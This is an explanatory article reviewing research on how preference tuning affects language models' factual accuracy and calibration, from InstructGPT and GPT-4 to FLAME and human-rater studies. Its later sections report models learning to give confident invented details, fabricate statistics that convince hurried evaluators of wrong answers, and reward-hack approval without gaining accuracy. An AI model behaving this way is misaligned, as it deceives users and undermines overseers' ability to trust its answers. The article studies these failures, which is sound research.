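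In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) turns these concerns into a philosophical argument. Raters prefer helpful, thorough and polished answers, and mark down admissions of uncertainty and refusals to answer. The reward model learns this preference, and training makes the language model assert things by default. DeVilling concludes that the result is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter cares only about the impression he makes, not whether his statements are true, while a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it. DeVilling applies the term to the way the system produces text and does not claim that a model has intentions.

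Knowing its own uncertainty better wouldn't make such a model honest. DeVilling imagines a model that reports 70% confidence on 50 trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, meaning its confidence matches its accuracy. But if it words every answer as "The answer is X", a user can't tell which 15 are wrong. Schulman's argument requires that the model have a sense of its uncertainty and be rewarded for expressing it, and DeVilling denies that ordinary preference data provides that reward.

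DeVilling's essay reports no new data, and its evidence is weaker than its conclusion requires. It cites a 2020 study of summarization to support the claim that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one, but summarization is a different task from answering questions from memory. The essay's examples don't isolate the effect of RLHF either. In one, a commercial model without access to a clock says that it is 3:47 PM in Tokyo, then apologizes when the user challenges it. A pretrained model could also give a plausible time, since conversations normally continue that way.

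Truth does have some effect on the reward. Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered overall ratings, though by much less than refusals did. Raters also don't always punish doubt. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", and the labelers had done so by favoring answers that hedged.

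DeVilling proposes collecting preferences from raters who penalize unjustified confidence and reward admissions of ignorance. This keeps preference tuning but changes the raters' instructions, so the objection is to general preferences as developers usually collect them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio goes further. In the podcast host Wiblin's summary, Bengio thinks both major stages of training give current systems implicit goals, and that these systems learn to please people rather than to be honest. Choosing better raters would not satisfy him, because he wants to train a different kind of model that assigns probabilities to claims.

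### Letting the chooser decide

Tian and colleagues also begin with the model's estimate of its own uncertainty and the flaws of training by imitation. They imagine a model that almost always answers "idk, probably Paris?" when asked where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The answer is right, but next-word training penalizes the model heavily if the training text words it differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many cities, including wrong ones, can get a better training score. They turned to factuality preferences because a reward that penalizes false statements could avoid this problem.

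On this view, the model learns whatever the chooser rewards, and the algorithm itself favors neither truth nor flattery. Ouyang and colleagues come close to this view when they write that InstructGPT's training reflected the preferences of a particular group of paid labelers, and that those preferences depended on the instructions OpenAI's researchers wrote.

The information available to whoever chooses the preferred answer matters as much as who makes the choice. Even a conscientious labeler can't penalize an invented citation without a way to look it up. Chen and colleagues argue that replacing the labeler with a language model doesn't solve this, because even the best models struggle to judge the facts in a long answer unaided. A checker with reference documents does better where good documents exist. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this approach leaves out niche subjects, so they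 also tried a check that relies on the model's own confidence in each claim instead of documents.

Training a model to pass a fact check can also make its answers worse in ways the check doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that answers every question with the same Wikipedia article, which would be accurate and detailed but useless. They suggest that the same problem explains why two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, made more unsupported claims than comparable models without reasoning training. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models has mostly rewarded success in mathematics and programming, so it didn't reward these models for getting other facts right.

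No result could count against this view if its supporters credited every gain in accuracy to a good chooser and blamed every loss on a bad one. Researchers can test it by keeping the model, prompts and algorithm the same and changing only how the preferred answer is chosen. If accuracy then barely changed, the chooser would matter less than Tian and colleagues suppose.

### Where the predictions differ

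The proponents didn't make a forecast for every case, so several entries in this table are inferences from their premises.

| | Preference tuning helps | Preference tuning rewards approval | The chooser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| General preferences | More accurate than after SFT, with more admissions of ignorance | No more accurate than after SFT, or less so, but more confident and longer | Varies with the labelers' instructions and evidence |
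| Factuality preferences | Larger gains, because the reward catches more errors | Fewer false claims, but still too confident unless the reward covers wording | Gains in what the check measures, possible losses in what it omits |
| Rare topics | More abstention | Confident invention that raters fail to notice | Gains only where the chooser has reliable evidence |
| Multi-hop questions | Some gain, weakened by having one score for the whole answer | Persuasive reasoning that can hide a false step | Gains only if the chooser checks the steps and the links between them |

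The predictions for general preferences conflict most directly. Testing them requires comparing the preference-tuned model with the SFT model, because a gain over the pretrained model could come from SFT.

Much of that conflict comes down to how often raters notice a false answer. In the scoring example, a correct answer earned 10 points, "I don't know" earned 2 and a false answer lost 10. Suppose raters notice a fraction $q$ of false answers, give the rest full marks and never reject a true one. The expected score for answering is then

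$$10p + (1-p)\big[10(1-q) - 10q\big] = 10 - 20\,q\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is still the probability that the answer is right. If raters notice every error, $q$ is 1 and answering pays only when $p$ is above 0.6, as before. If they notice half, it pays whenever $p$ is above 0.2. Once they notice fewer than 40%, answering always pays, even when the model is certain to be wrong. Real preference data doesn't assign points this neatly, but the example shows how the same training method could produce Schulman's careful model or DeVilling's polite liar.

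Tuning on factuality preferences is a weaker test of whether preference tuning helps in general, because under all three views it should reduce false claims. The views differ on its side effects. Chen and colleagues expect a model trained on precision alone to give shorter, less detailed answers, while DeVilling's argument implies that the remaining errors will sound as certain as before.

The views' predictions differ more on rare topics, because the model knows less and the rater is less likely to notice a mistake. If Schulman is right, a tuned model should abstain more often on obscure people than on famous ones. If approval drives the result, the model should write about both with equal confidence. An automatic checker tends to reject true claims when it can't find evidence, so training with one could instead teach the model to leave out obscure facts it knows.

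With multi-hop questions, a single score for the whole answer can reward a correct conclusion that rests on a false fact. Process reward models, which score each step, would help, but DeVilling objects that current versions still penalize a model for answering "I don't know" partway through. Developers choose how to score the steps, though, and could give a model credit for stopping when it lacks a fact.

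## What happens to factual accuracy when models are tuned on general preferences

Tuning on general preferences has raised factual accuracy in some tests and lowered it in others, sometimes for the same model. It made OpenAI's larger models better at rejecting popular misconceptions. In biographies written by Meta's Llama-2 70B, it added some true claims and more than twice as many unsupported ones. The results also depend heavily on the baseline, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes accuracy before preference tuning begins, sometimes by more than preference tuning does.

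### InstructGPT against GPT-3 and against SFT

People cite InstructGPT both as evidence that RLHF makes models more truthful and as evidence that it makes them hallucinate more. Ouyang and colleagues used two tests. The first was TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. For the second, labelers marked which answers contained made-up information when customers had asked for something, such as a summary, that should use only the text supplied. This second test measures faithfulness to that text rather than factuality.

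InstructGPT beat GPT-3, the pretrained model it came from, on both tests. It made up information in 21% of the answers, against 41% for GPT-3, and it answered TruthfulQA questions truthfully and informatively about twice as often. The announcement of the models, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), made the same two claims. But the charts in that post also covered the SFT model, and there OpenAI reported these figures:

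| | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Answers with made-up information (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |

The post's rate for RLHF is lower than the paper's 21%, perhaps because the two figures come from different versions of the model. Both rates are more than double the SFT model's. SFT cut answers with made-up information by about four-fifths and slightly lowered the TruthfulQA score. RLHF then doubled the TruthfulQA score but brought back some of the made-up information. The readers' claim that RLHF made hallucination worse is therefore true for answers based on a supplied text, but not for questions about popular misconceptions.

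Length may explain part of the rise in made-up information from SFT to RLHF. The labelers marked whole answers, and a longer answer has more places to go wrong. If each sentence had a 2.7% chance of adding something that isn't in the source, about 8% of three-sentence answers and 17% of seven-sentence answers would contain made-up information, which is almost exactly the change between the two models. Ouyang and colleagues suspected, from a separate test of toxic language, that their SFT model wrote very short or broken answers. If it also wrote very short summaries, the RLHF model may have been no less accurate per sentence, but we can't tell from rates per answer.

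Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest SFT model 73% of the time. Requests for summaries, extracts and answers from a supplied text were less than a tenth of the prompts used to train the reward model. If the test prompts had a similar mix, most of that preference came from other kinds of request, so it doesn't show that labelers liked the made-up information.

Ouyang and colleagues call the gain on TruthfulQA "small but significant", but the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the RLHF models tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, and GPT-3 was worse at this. This partly supports Schulman's argument that reinforcement learning can teach a model to hold back, although here the models held back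 because the prompt told them to.

Without such an instruction, an answer could combine cautious wording with invented claims. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It replied that there was no clear answer, then credited "some experts" with the theory that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its meditative state. It ended by saying that no hard scientific evidence supports any of the theories. The experts are invented, but a rater might still reward the caution at the beginning and end. Ouyang and colleagues chose this prompt to show a weakness, which they attributed to a shortage of training prompts with false premises.

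RLHF also lowered InstructGPT's scores on SQuAD and DROP, which test how well a model answers questions about a passage. Mixing pretraining text into the RLHF training reversed much of the decline, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP and on the version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions.

### GPT-4's knowledge and its calibration

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on multiple-choice exam questions. The pretrained model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%, so RLHF barely improved its exam performance. OpenAI had already described InstructGPT's training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 had but rarely showed with prompting alone. That training used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining, so it was unlikely to teach the model many new facts.

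The result was different on TruthfulQA, where the pretrained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, but far better after RLHF. OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so memorized answers may account for some of the gain. In the report's examples, the tuned model correctly rejected the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks, but it still made a factual error. When asked for the surname of a rock singer called Elvis who was the son of an actor, it chose Presley instead of Perkins. A general suspicion of sayings is enough to reject the one about old dogs but doesn't help with the Elvis question, which requires knowing a specific fact about the singer's father.

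OpenAI also tested GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, by grouping the answer options according to the probability the model gave them. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched the share of options in each group that were correct. After post-training, the model was significantly less calibrated.

The formula for the exact solution to RLHF's objective suggests one way this could happen. Suppose a pretrained model assigns well-calibrated probabilities of 70% to answer A and 30% to answer B. If the reward model scores A 0.8 higher than B, training with $\beta$ at 1 would raise the probability of A to 84%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it would rise above 99.9%, even though A is still correct only 70% of the time. This calculation is idealized and doesn't measure GPT-4's behavior, but it shows how rewarding the likelier answer can remove useful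 information about uncertainty even when the reward model ranks the answers correctly.

OpenAI compared the pretrained model with the finished one and gave no figures for a model after SFT alone. The loss of calibration could therefore come from SFT, from RLHF or from both. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) separates the two stages in smaller open models. It measures calibration with the expected calibration error:

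$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\,\big|$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers, and each group $b$ contains answers with similar confidence. Within a group, $n_b$ is the number of answers, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is the average confidence. An error of zero means perfect calibration.

With Llama3-8B answering directly, reinforcement learning with PPO raised accuracy from 87.3% after SFT to 91.1% on SciQ, a set of science questions, and from 71.8% to 76.4% on CommonsenseQA. Calibration error fell from 0.093 to 0.068 on SciQ and from 0.208 to 0.173 on CommonsenseQA. With Mistral-7B, accuracy rose by less than a point on each test, and calibration error rose slightly. So preference tuning can raise accuracy over SFT on short questions, and it doesn't always damage calibration.

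In the same experiments, Llama3-8B was already severely miscalibrated before PPO began. After SFT, it answered only 12% of school mathematics problems correctly when it had to answer without writing out any working, and its calibration error was 0.86. If that error was all overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 98%. PPO raised the error only slightly, to 0.88.

### Small models trained on Anthropic's comparisons

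In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li and colleagues measured truthfulness in the pretrained model, after SFT, and after PPO or DPO. They used Llama-7B and three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The training data was about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") collection, each with a conversation, a chosen answer and a rejected one. For SFT, they trained each model to imitate the chosen answers, and then ran PPO and DPO separately from that same starting point. The reward model for PPO picked the human choice in 69% of the comparisons it hadn't seen.

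Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average across the four models and both methods, and SFT contributed the most. The figure is probably relative, since the same paper reports that a bias score which can't exceed 1 rose "by 150%". A relative fall of 25% would take a model from, say, 32% to 24%. The models chose among four or five options, so guessing would score 20% to 25%. If these small models started near that level, they had only a few points to lose, which would explain why the chart's caption says that truthfulness "slightly decreases".

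A language model wrote the answers in the HH collection, so SFT here trained models to copy an older assistant's preferred outputs, including their errors. Although these answers came from preference data, SFT did not compare them with the rejected ones. Li and colleagues therefore have stronger evidence against imitating this collection than against PPO or DPO.

Li and colleagues expected larger models to behave the same way, because earlier research had found that larger models are not inherently more trustworthy. GPT-4's improvement on TruthfulQA goes against that expectation, though OpenAI used its own data as well as a much larger model. Li and colleagues also used only the multiple-choice form of the test, which is weak evidence about long answers.

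### What happens in long answers

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, ran the most useful comparison for long answers, because they counted supported and unsupported claims before and after ordinary preference tuning. They first trained Llama-2 70B to imitate 3,200 answers written by people for Open Assistant, a volunteer project. They then tuned this SFT model with DPO, using its own grades instead of human comparisons to decide which answers were preferred. The model graded its answers from 1 to 5 on how well they followed the instruction.

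A GPT-4 judge preferred the DPO-tuned model's answers to the SFT model's on 72.9% of a standard set of instructions. Lin and colleagues then used FActScore to score the tuned model's factual accuracy on three sets of prompts: requests for biographies of the 183 people in Min and colleagues' original test, 241 everyday requests that call for facts (Alpaca Fact), and 141 knowledge-heavy requests from several sources (FAVA).

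| SFT → DPO | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 44.7% → 42.3% | 38.6% → 41.6% | 54.4% → 52.9% |
| Supported claims per answer | 21.1 → 24.6 | 16.7 → 22.9 | 21.2 → 28.1 |
| Unsupported claims per answer | 26.8 → 35.0 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 25.8 → 26.8 |
| Unsupported share of the net increase | 70% | 47% | 13% |
| Average length | 1,221 → 1,494 | 969 → 1,586 | 912 → 1,540 |

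In the biographies, tuning added an average of 3.5 supported claims and 8.2 unsupported ones to each answer. Only about 30% of the added claims were supported, compared with 44.7% of claims before tuning, so precision fell. On Alpaca Fact, a little over half of the added claims were supported, compared with 38.6% before tuning, so precision rose. A preference for detail can therefore raise or lower precision, depending on whether the model has true details left to add.

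The FAVA results are harder to interpret because whether DPO made the answers more accurate depends on whether one counts answers or claims. FActScore gives each answer equal weight, however many claims it contains, and by that measure average precision fell. If all the claims were pooled instead, precision would rise from 45% to 51%, because the tuned model added seven supported claims for every unsupported one.

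Lin and colleagues attribute the rise in unsupported claims to a reward that favors longer, more detailed answers. Length alone can't explain it, because the rise was largest in biographies, which grew by only 22%, while answers on Alpaca Fact and FAVA grew by more than 60%. The model's knowledge of the subject seems to matter more, since many of the people in the biography test are obscure.

Biographies of two people show the same pattern. Ji Sung's name appears often in training text, and every version of the model wrote a detailed and mostly correct account of him. Marianne McAndrew's name is rare in training text, and the SFT model wrote relatively little about her, while the model after DPO wrote a detailed biography with many errors. The approval view predicts this kind of confident invention on rare topics, although two names are only an illustration.

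Lin and colleagues also ran ordinary DPO from a second starting point, an SFT model they had trained to be more accurate. Precision on biographies fell again, from 49.5% to 46.3%, and 69% of the added claims were unsupported, nearly the same share as before. Precision rose on the other two sets, including FAVA, where it had fallen slightly in the first run.

Some of the 8.2 extra unsupported claims per biography may be true, because Wikipedia is less likely to mention the finer details of little-known people's lives. Lin and colleagues scored written answers to TruthfulQA with two measures of word overlap, BLEU and ROUGE. After DPO, one score fell and the other rose, probably because the answers had become longer, so this test adds little evidence about factual accuracy.

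### Training on more factual text made a model less factual

SFT lowered the 70B model's precision on biographies more than DPO did. The pretrained model, given five sample biographies to follow, scored 53.1%, with 15.3 supported claims and 13.5 unsupported ones. After SFT on answers written by people, it scored 44.7%. It made more claims, and about 70% of the additional ones were again unsupported. Human answers are presumably more accurate than the model's own, so this looks like the problem Schulman described, in which the training examples contain facts the model never learned.

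Lin and colleagues tested this more directly in a pilot study that trained Llama-2 7B only on biographies of 500 people. To get training text more factual than the model's own, they had the pretrained model write biographies from passages it retrieved with a search tool, which raised its precision from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained versions of the model on these biographies and on the ones it had written from memory.

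| Llama-2 7B on biographies | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, from memory | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with retrieval | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on text from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on retrieved text | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, winner and loser both from memory, chosen by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, winner from retrieval and loser from memory | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

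The trained models had to write from memory, without the search tool. Training the model to imitate the more factual biographies made it slightly less accurate than training it to imitate its own. Using them as the preferred responses in DPO was much worse. Precision fell to 23.5%, and the model made 50% more unsupported claims than the SFT model trained on the same text. The model could copy the style of a well-researched biography, including its dates and details, without having the research behind it.

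In the DPO results, the effect of training on accuracy depended on where the answers came from as well as who or what compared them. The retrieved biographies were more accurate on average, so always choosing them usually meant choosing the more factual answer, but training on those choices still increased false claims. Training improved accuracy when the model had written both biographies from memory and the one with the higher FActScore was chosen.

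The pilot also suggests that Schulman's objection to imitation applies to preference tuning when a stronger model wrote the preferred answers, as in the data for Olmo 3. But Lin and colleagues did not test which facts the model had already learned, so their explanation is an inference. Biographies written with and without retrieval may also differ in style, and DPO may have pushed the model toward a style that happens to produce more claims. The experiment used one small model and one kind of question.

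### Repairing both steps

Lin and colleagues changed the SFT step first. They had a model sort the training instructions into those that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig that goes to the moon. For the instructions that don't call for facts, they kept the answers written by people. For the factual ones, they used answers the pretrained model wrote when given five similar examples. This keeps most facts that are unfamiliar to the model out of the training data.

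In the preference step, Lin and colleagues kept the ordinary pairs and added a second set for factual requests. A checker with access to retrieved evidence scored the factual precision of several answers to each request, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the winner and the loser. They discarded a pair if its instruction-following scores differed by more than half a point, so that the model wouldn't learn to give up one quality for the other.

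| Llama-2 70B | Precision on biographies | Precision on Alpaca Fact | Wins against the ordinary recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT, ordinary DPO | 42.3% | 41.6% | 50.0% (itself) |
| Ordinary SFT, new DPO | 44.9% | 45.0% | 51.7% |
| New SFT, ordinary DPO | 46.3% | 43.9% | 50.4% |
| New SFT, new DPO | 47.9% | 48.7% | 51.2% |

The fully repaired model had higher precision on biographies than the ordinary one (47.9% against 42.3%) and followed instructions no worse. It made slightly more supported claims (25.9 against 24.6) and fewer unsupported ones (28.5 against 35.0). On FAVA, its precision was 58.9%, against 52.9% for the ordinary model.

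Changing the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data raised precision more on biographies, while the extra preference pairs raised it more on Alpaca Fact. Part of the study's improvement therefore came from SFT, before preference tuning began. Training on only the factual preference pairs also raised precision, to 47.1% on biographies, but that model won only 40.8% of comparisons against the model trained the ordinary way.

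General preferences and accuracy are therefore compatible, at least in this setting. Lin and colleagues considered only accuracy and following instructions, and say they don't know whether the two would conflict in the much larger training runs that developers use.

### Why Llama-2-Chat wins in one study and loses in another

RLHF seems to have made Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own preference-tuned version of Llama 2, more factual in one comparison and less factual in another. Tian and colleagues measured a precision of 74.8% in biographies by the 7B version, against 70.1% for an SFT model of the same size. Lin and colleagues got 33.2% for the 70B version and 44.7% for their SFT model.

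The two studies differ in model size, SFT baseline and the people in the test. The different people and the different ways of checking claims probably explain why the scores are so far apart. In Lin and colleagues' pilot, none of the 7B models that wrote from memory scored above 41.6%, while Tian and colleagues' 7B SFT model scored 70.1%. Even the 70B models in Lin and colleagues' study scored far lower than Tian and colleagues' 7B models. Larger models normally know more, so Lin and colleagues' test must have been much harder or much stricter.

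The baselines matter as much, because Meta did not build Llama-2-Chat on either team's SFT model. It used its own proprietary data for both SFT and RLHF, so each comparison mixes the effect of Meta's RLHF with that of different SFT data. Chat can therefore look better or worse depending on the strength of the SFT model it is compared with, even if the effect of RLHF is the same.

Size alone doesn't explain the reversal. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), which also used Llama 2 7B, reports that Llama 2 Chat did worse than a supervised baseline called Factuality SFT. Chat's results in Lin and colleagues' study were mixed. On Alpaca Fact, it scored slightly higher than their SFT model (39.3% against 38.6%) and made more supported claims per answer (22.3 against 16.7). On biographies of obscure people, Chat also made more claims than the SFT model, but most of the extra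 ones were unsupported. It averaged 23.4 supported and 43.6 unsupported claims, against 21.1 and 26.8 for the SFT model.

Isolating the effect of RLHF on Llama-2-Chat would require comparing it with the SFT model that Meta started from, using the same people and the same checker. Until someone does this, both results are weak evidence of that effect.

### Figures for current models

The models in these experiments are old (GPT-3 dates from 2020 and Llama 2 from 2023), and developers have since added more stages to their training. A finished assistant's hallucination rate helps people decide whether to trust it, but on its own it can't show what preference tuning contributed. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on its internal tests of factual accuracy. Both models had gone through RLHF and their pretraining differed, so the gain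 provides almost no evidence about the effect of RLHF.

The same caution applies to independent rankings of released models and to the hallucination rates in a 2026 system card, the safety document published with a new model. A new release may have better pretraining data, longer reasoning or a search tool, and any of these can change the rate. Isolating the effect of preference tuning requires comparing two checkpoints from the same training run, one from just before the preference stage and one from just after, on the same questions, with the same checker and with search turned off.

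Calibration is one area where researchers still report harm. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (September 2026) argues that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen calibration even when accuracy improves. It bases this claim on the GPT-4 report, which compared only the first and last stages of one model's training. The paper also points to causes other than preferences. In one 2026 experiment, instruction-tuned models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the user supplied it, so the chat format also contributes to overconfidence.

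Benchmark scoring also encourages guessing. Most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. A developer who selects models by their benchmark scores will therefore favor models that guess, even if the preference data rewards admitting uncertainty.

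## Whether human judges notice factual errors in the answers they rate

People who rate answers miss most of the factual errors in them, and they miss more when an answer is confidently worded. Researchers disagree about how training on such ratings affects a model. The best-known experiment found that RLHF made a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right. Another team then found serious faults in the training setup, and when they fixed these faults, the model became more accurate instead.

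In the earlier scoring example, guessing is always the better strategy if raters notice fewer than 40% of false answers. Some of these studies allow a rough estimate of the share raters notice.

### What a factual error costs an answer

Hosking and colleagues gave the same 900 texts to two groups of crowd workers. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models from 2023 wrote most of them, and people wrote the rest. One group scored each text from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. The other group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained, including factual errors, repetition, misstatements of the request and refusals to answer.

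Hosking and colleagues then predicted each text's overall score from its error labels:

$$\text{score} \approx b - \sum_{k} w_k\, e_k$$

Here $b$ is the score of a text with no errors, $e_k$ records whether the labelers found error $k$, and $w_k$ is the number of points that error subtracts from the score. The weights come from Lasso, a form of regression that sets the weights of unimportant factors to zero. Six of the ten errors had nonzero weights. Refusals had the largest, while factual errors and misstatements of the request had much smaller ones.

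A small weight could mean that raters don't mind factual errors or that they don't notice them. The second explanation is at least partly right, because even people looking for factual errors had trouble seeing them. Agreement among the labelers was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the labelers missed many errors, some of the texts they marked as accurate were wrong, and the regression would understate how much an error lowers a rating once the rater notices it.

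Labelers' factuality ratings also reflected general dislike of a text. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed labelers a text that a model had written for a different prompt. Labelers marked these texts as less factual, although their instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request.

The order of the questions also affected the overall scores, which followed the errors more closely when people had to look for errors first. A developer could therefore make factual errors count for more by asking raters to check the facts before giving an overall score, but this wouldn't help with errors the raters miss.

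### Confident wording hides errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language. Crowd workers labeled the errors in 1,500 texts, and the researchers carefully checked about 300 of those texts to estimate the true errors. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style | Texts with factual errors, crowd workers | Texts with factual errors, researchers | First rate as a share of the second |
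|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Among the first three styles, the crowd workers found the most errors in the cautious texts, which actually had the fewest, and the fewest in the assertive texts, which had the most. Complex language did not have the same effect. Cautious texts also received the lowest overall scores, probably partly because nearly a quarter of them were refusals.

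The last column may overstate the share of errors that crowd workers noticed, since some of their flags may have been mistaken. For ordinary and assertive texts, the share is far below the 40% at which guessing is always worthwhile. For cautious texts, it is above 40%, and by the same formula answering would be worthwhile only when the model is more than about 30% sure. This rough calculation suggests that a model that guesses would do best to guess confidently.

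The labelers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little reason to spend long on it. They earned £0.60 per pair of texts, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. Professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check a single biography.

The researchers checked only about 60 texts in each style and found between 6 and 15 faulty ones in each, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be partly luck. They also knew what they expected to find, which could have biased their counts. But the gap between their counts and the crowd's is large in every style, which is hard to explain by chance.

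### An experiment with readers in a hurry

Hosking and colleagues studied only models that had already been trained. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the same model before and after RLHF to find out whether training makes errors harder to spot. The study used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Other readers, with no time limit, had already established which answer was correct.

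Wen and colleagues took Llama-2-7B, after SFT on 531 examples of answers with arguments, and trained it with PPO in two separate runs. One run used a task-specific reward model, trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. The other used a reward model trained on general preferences, taken from about 39,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer.

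Wen and colleagues then hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The evaluators could see the passage, but reading one of that length takes about 15 minutes at a normal pace. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. In a parallel experiment with programming problems and a different 7B model, ten students had ten minutes to evaluate each program.

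| Before RLHF → after RLHF | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three runs, so the evaluators' higher approval did not reflect more correct answers. With the task-specific reward, their verdicts became less accurate than chance. They rejected 53% to 59% of the wrong answers about passages before training, but only 30% to 35% afterwards.

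After RLHF, the model's arguments were more coherent but no more correct. The SFT model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which revealed the error. The RLHF model argued consistently for one answer and supported it with more convincing made-up evidence. One question was whether redirecting funds to open-access journals would improve publications or bring publishers more money. The model chose the wrong answer and backed it with fabricated statistics, and the evaluator replied that the "statement and statistics" showed the answer was right.

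Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF. More than 70% of them made more mistakes after training in both passage runs, so the result can't be due to a few gullible people. In another run, which rewarded the model only for correct answers, accuracy rose and acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning by itself.

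### The reward model that never saw the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran this experiment, intending to build on it, and found that the trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of their answers. Even the SFT model had answered B 88.5% of the time.

They traced this to two faults in the code. The reward models scored each argument without being given the passage it was about. The model in training was given the passage, but the program cut it off after a few hundred tokens. When Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages, it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to settle the question.

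Under those conditions, the model could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have identified it anyway. The model could still raise its score by giving answers that were more convincing to a judge who hadn't read the passage.

Chandna and colleagues repaired the version with the general reward model. They gave the whole passage to both the reward model and the model in training. Llama 2 can't process texts that long, so they replaced it with Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before it answered and rewrote the reward model's instructions.

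| Run with the general reward model | Passage | Accuracy before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | Cut short, and hidden from the reward model | About 52% → about 50% |
| Llama 3.1 and new instructions | Cut short, and hidden from the reward model | Little better than guessing after training |
| Llama 3.1 and new instructions | Shown in full to both | 49% → 72% |

A training curve in their appendix starts lower, at 36%, and ends at 70%, still a large gain. Only the passage changed between the last two rows, so comparing them isolates its effect. A reward model that could read the passage made the answers considerably more accurate when the model it scored could read it too.

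Chandna and colleagues also attribute the original reward hacking, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, entirely to the missing text. But accuracy did not fall in the middle row's run either, even though the text was still missing. The new model or the new instructions must have had some effect, and the team did not test the two separately. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and the team had a tight budget.

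Chandna and colleagues also left out the human evaluators. Wen and colleagues' main finding was that people accepted more wrong answers, and this could still happen when accuracy holds steady or improves. A model that is right 72% of the time might argue very persuasively for the 28% of its answers that are wrong. Chandna and colleagues expect that a model that doesn't fool the reward model won't fool people, which is plausible but untested. They also didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model, although it had the same blind spot.

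Their repaired reward model also had more help than ordinary preference training provides. It was told to judge whether the argument and the answer were correct, and how to distinguish real quotations of the passage from unverified ones. The model in training was told that a checker would verify its quotations. This makes the experiment somewhat closer to training on factuality preferences, so the 72% may overstate what general preferences achieve when the judge only has access to the document.

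The original authors replied that they had limited the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check long documents either. They added that popular training software often truncates text and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. The first author also pointed to earlier research in which human judges hadn't seen the whole passage. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other aids, including a tool that verified quotations.

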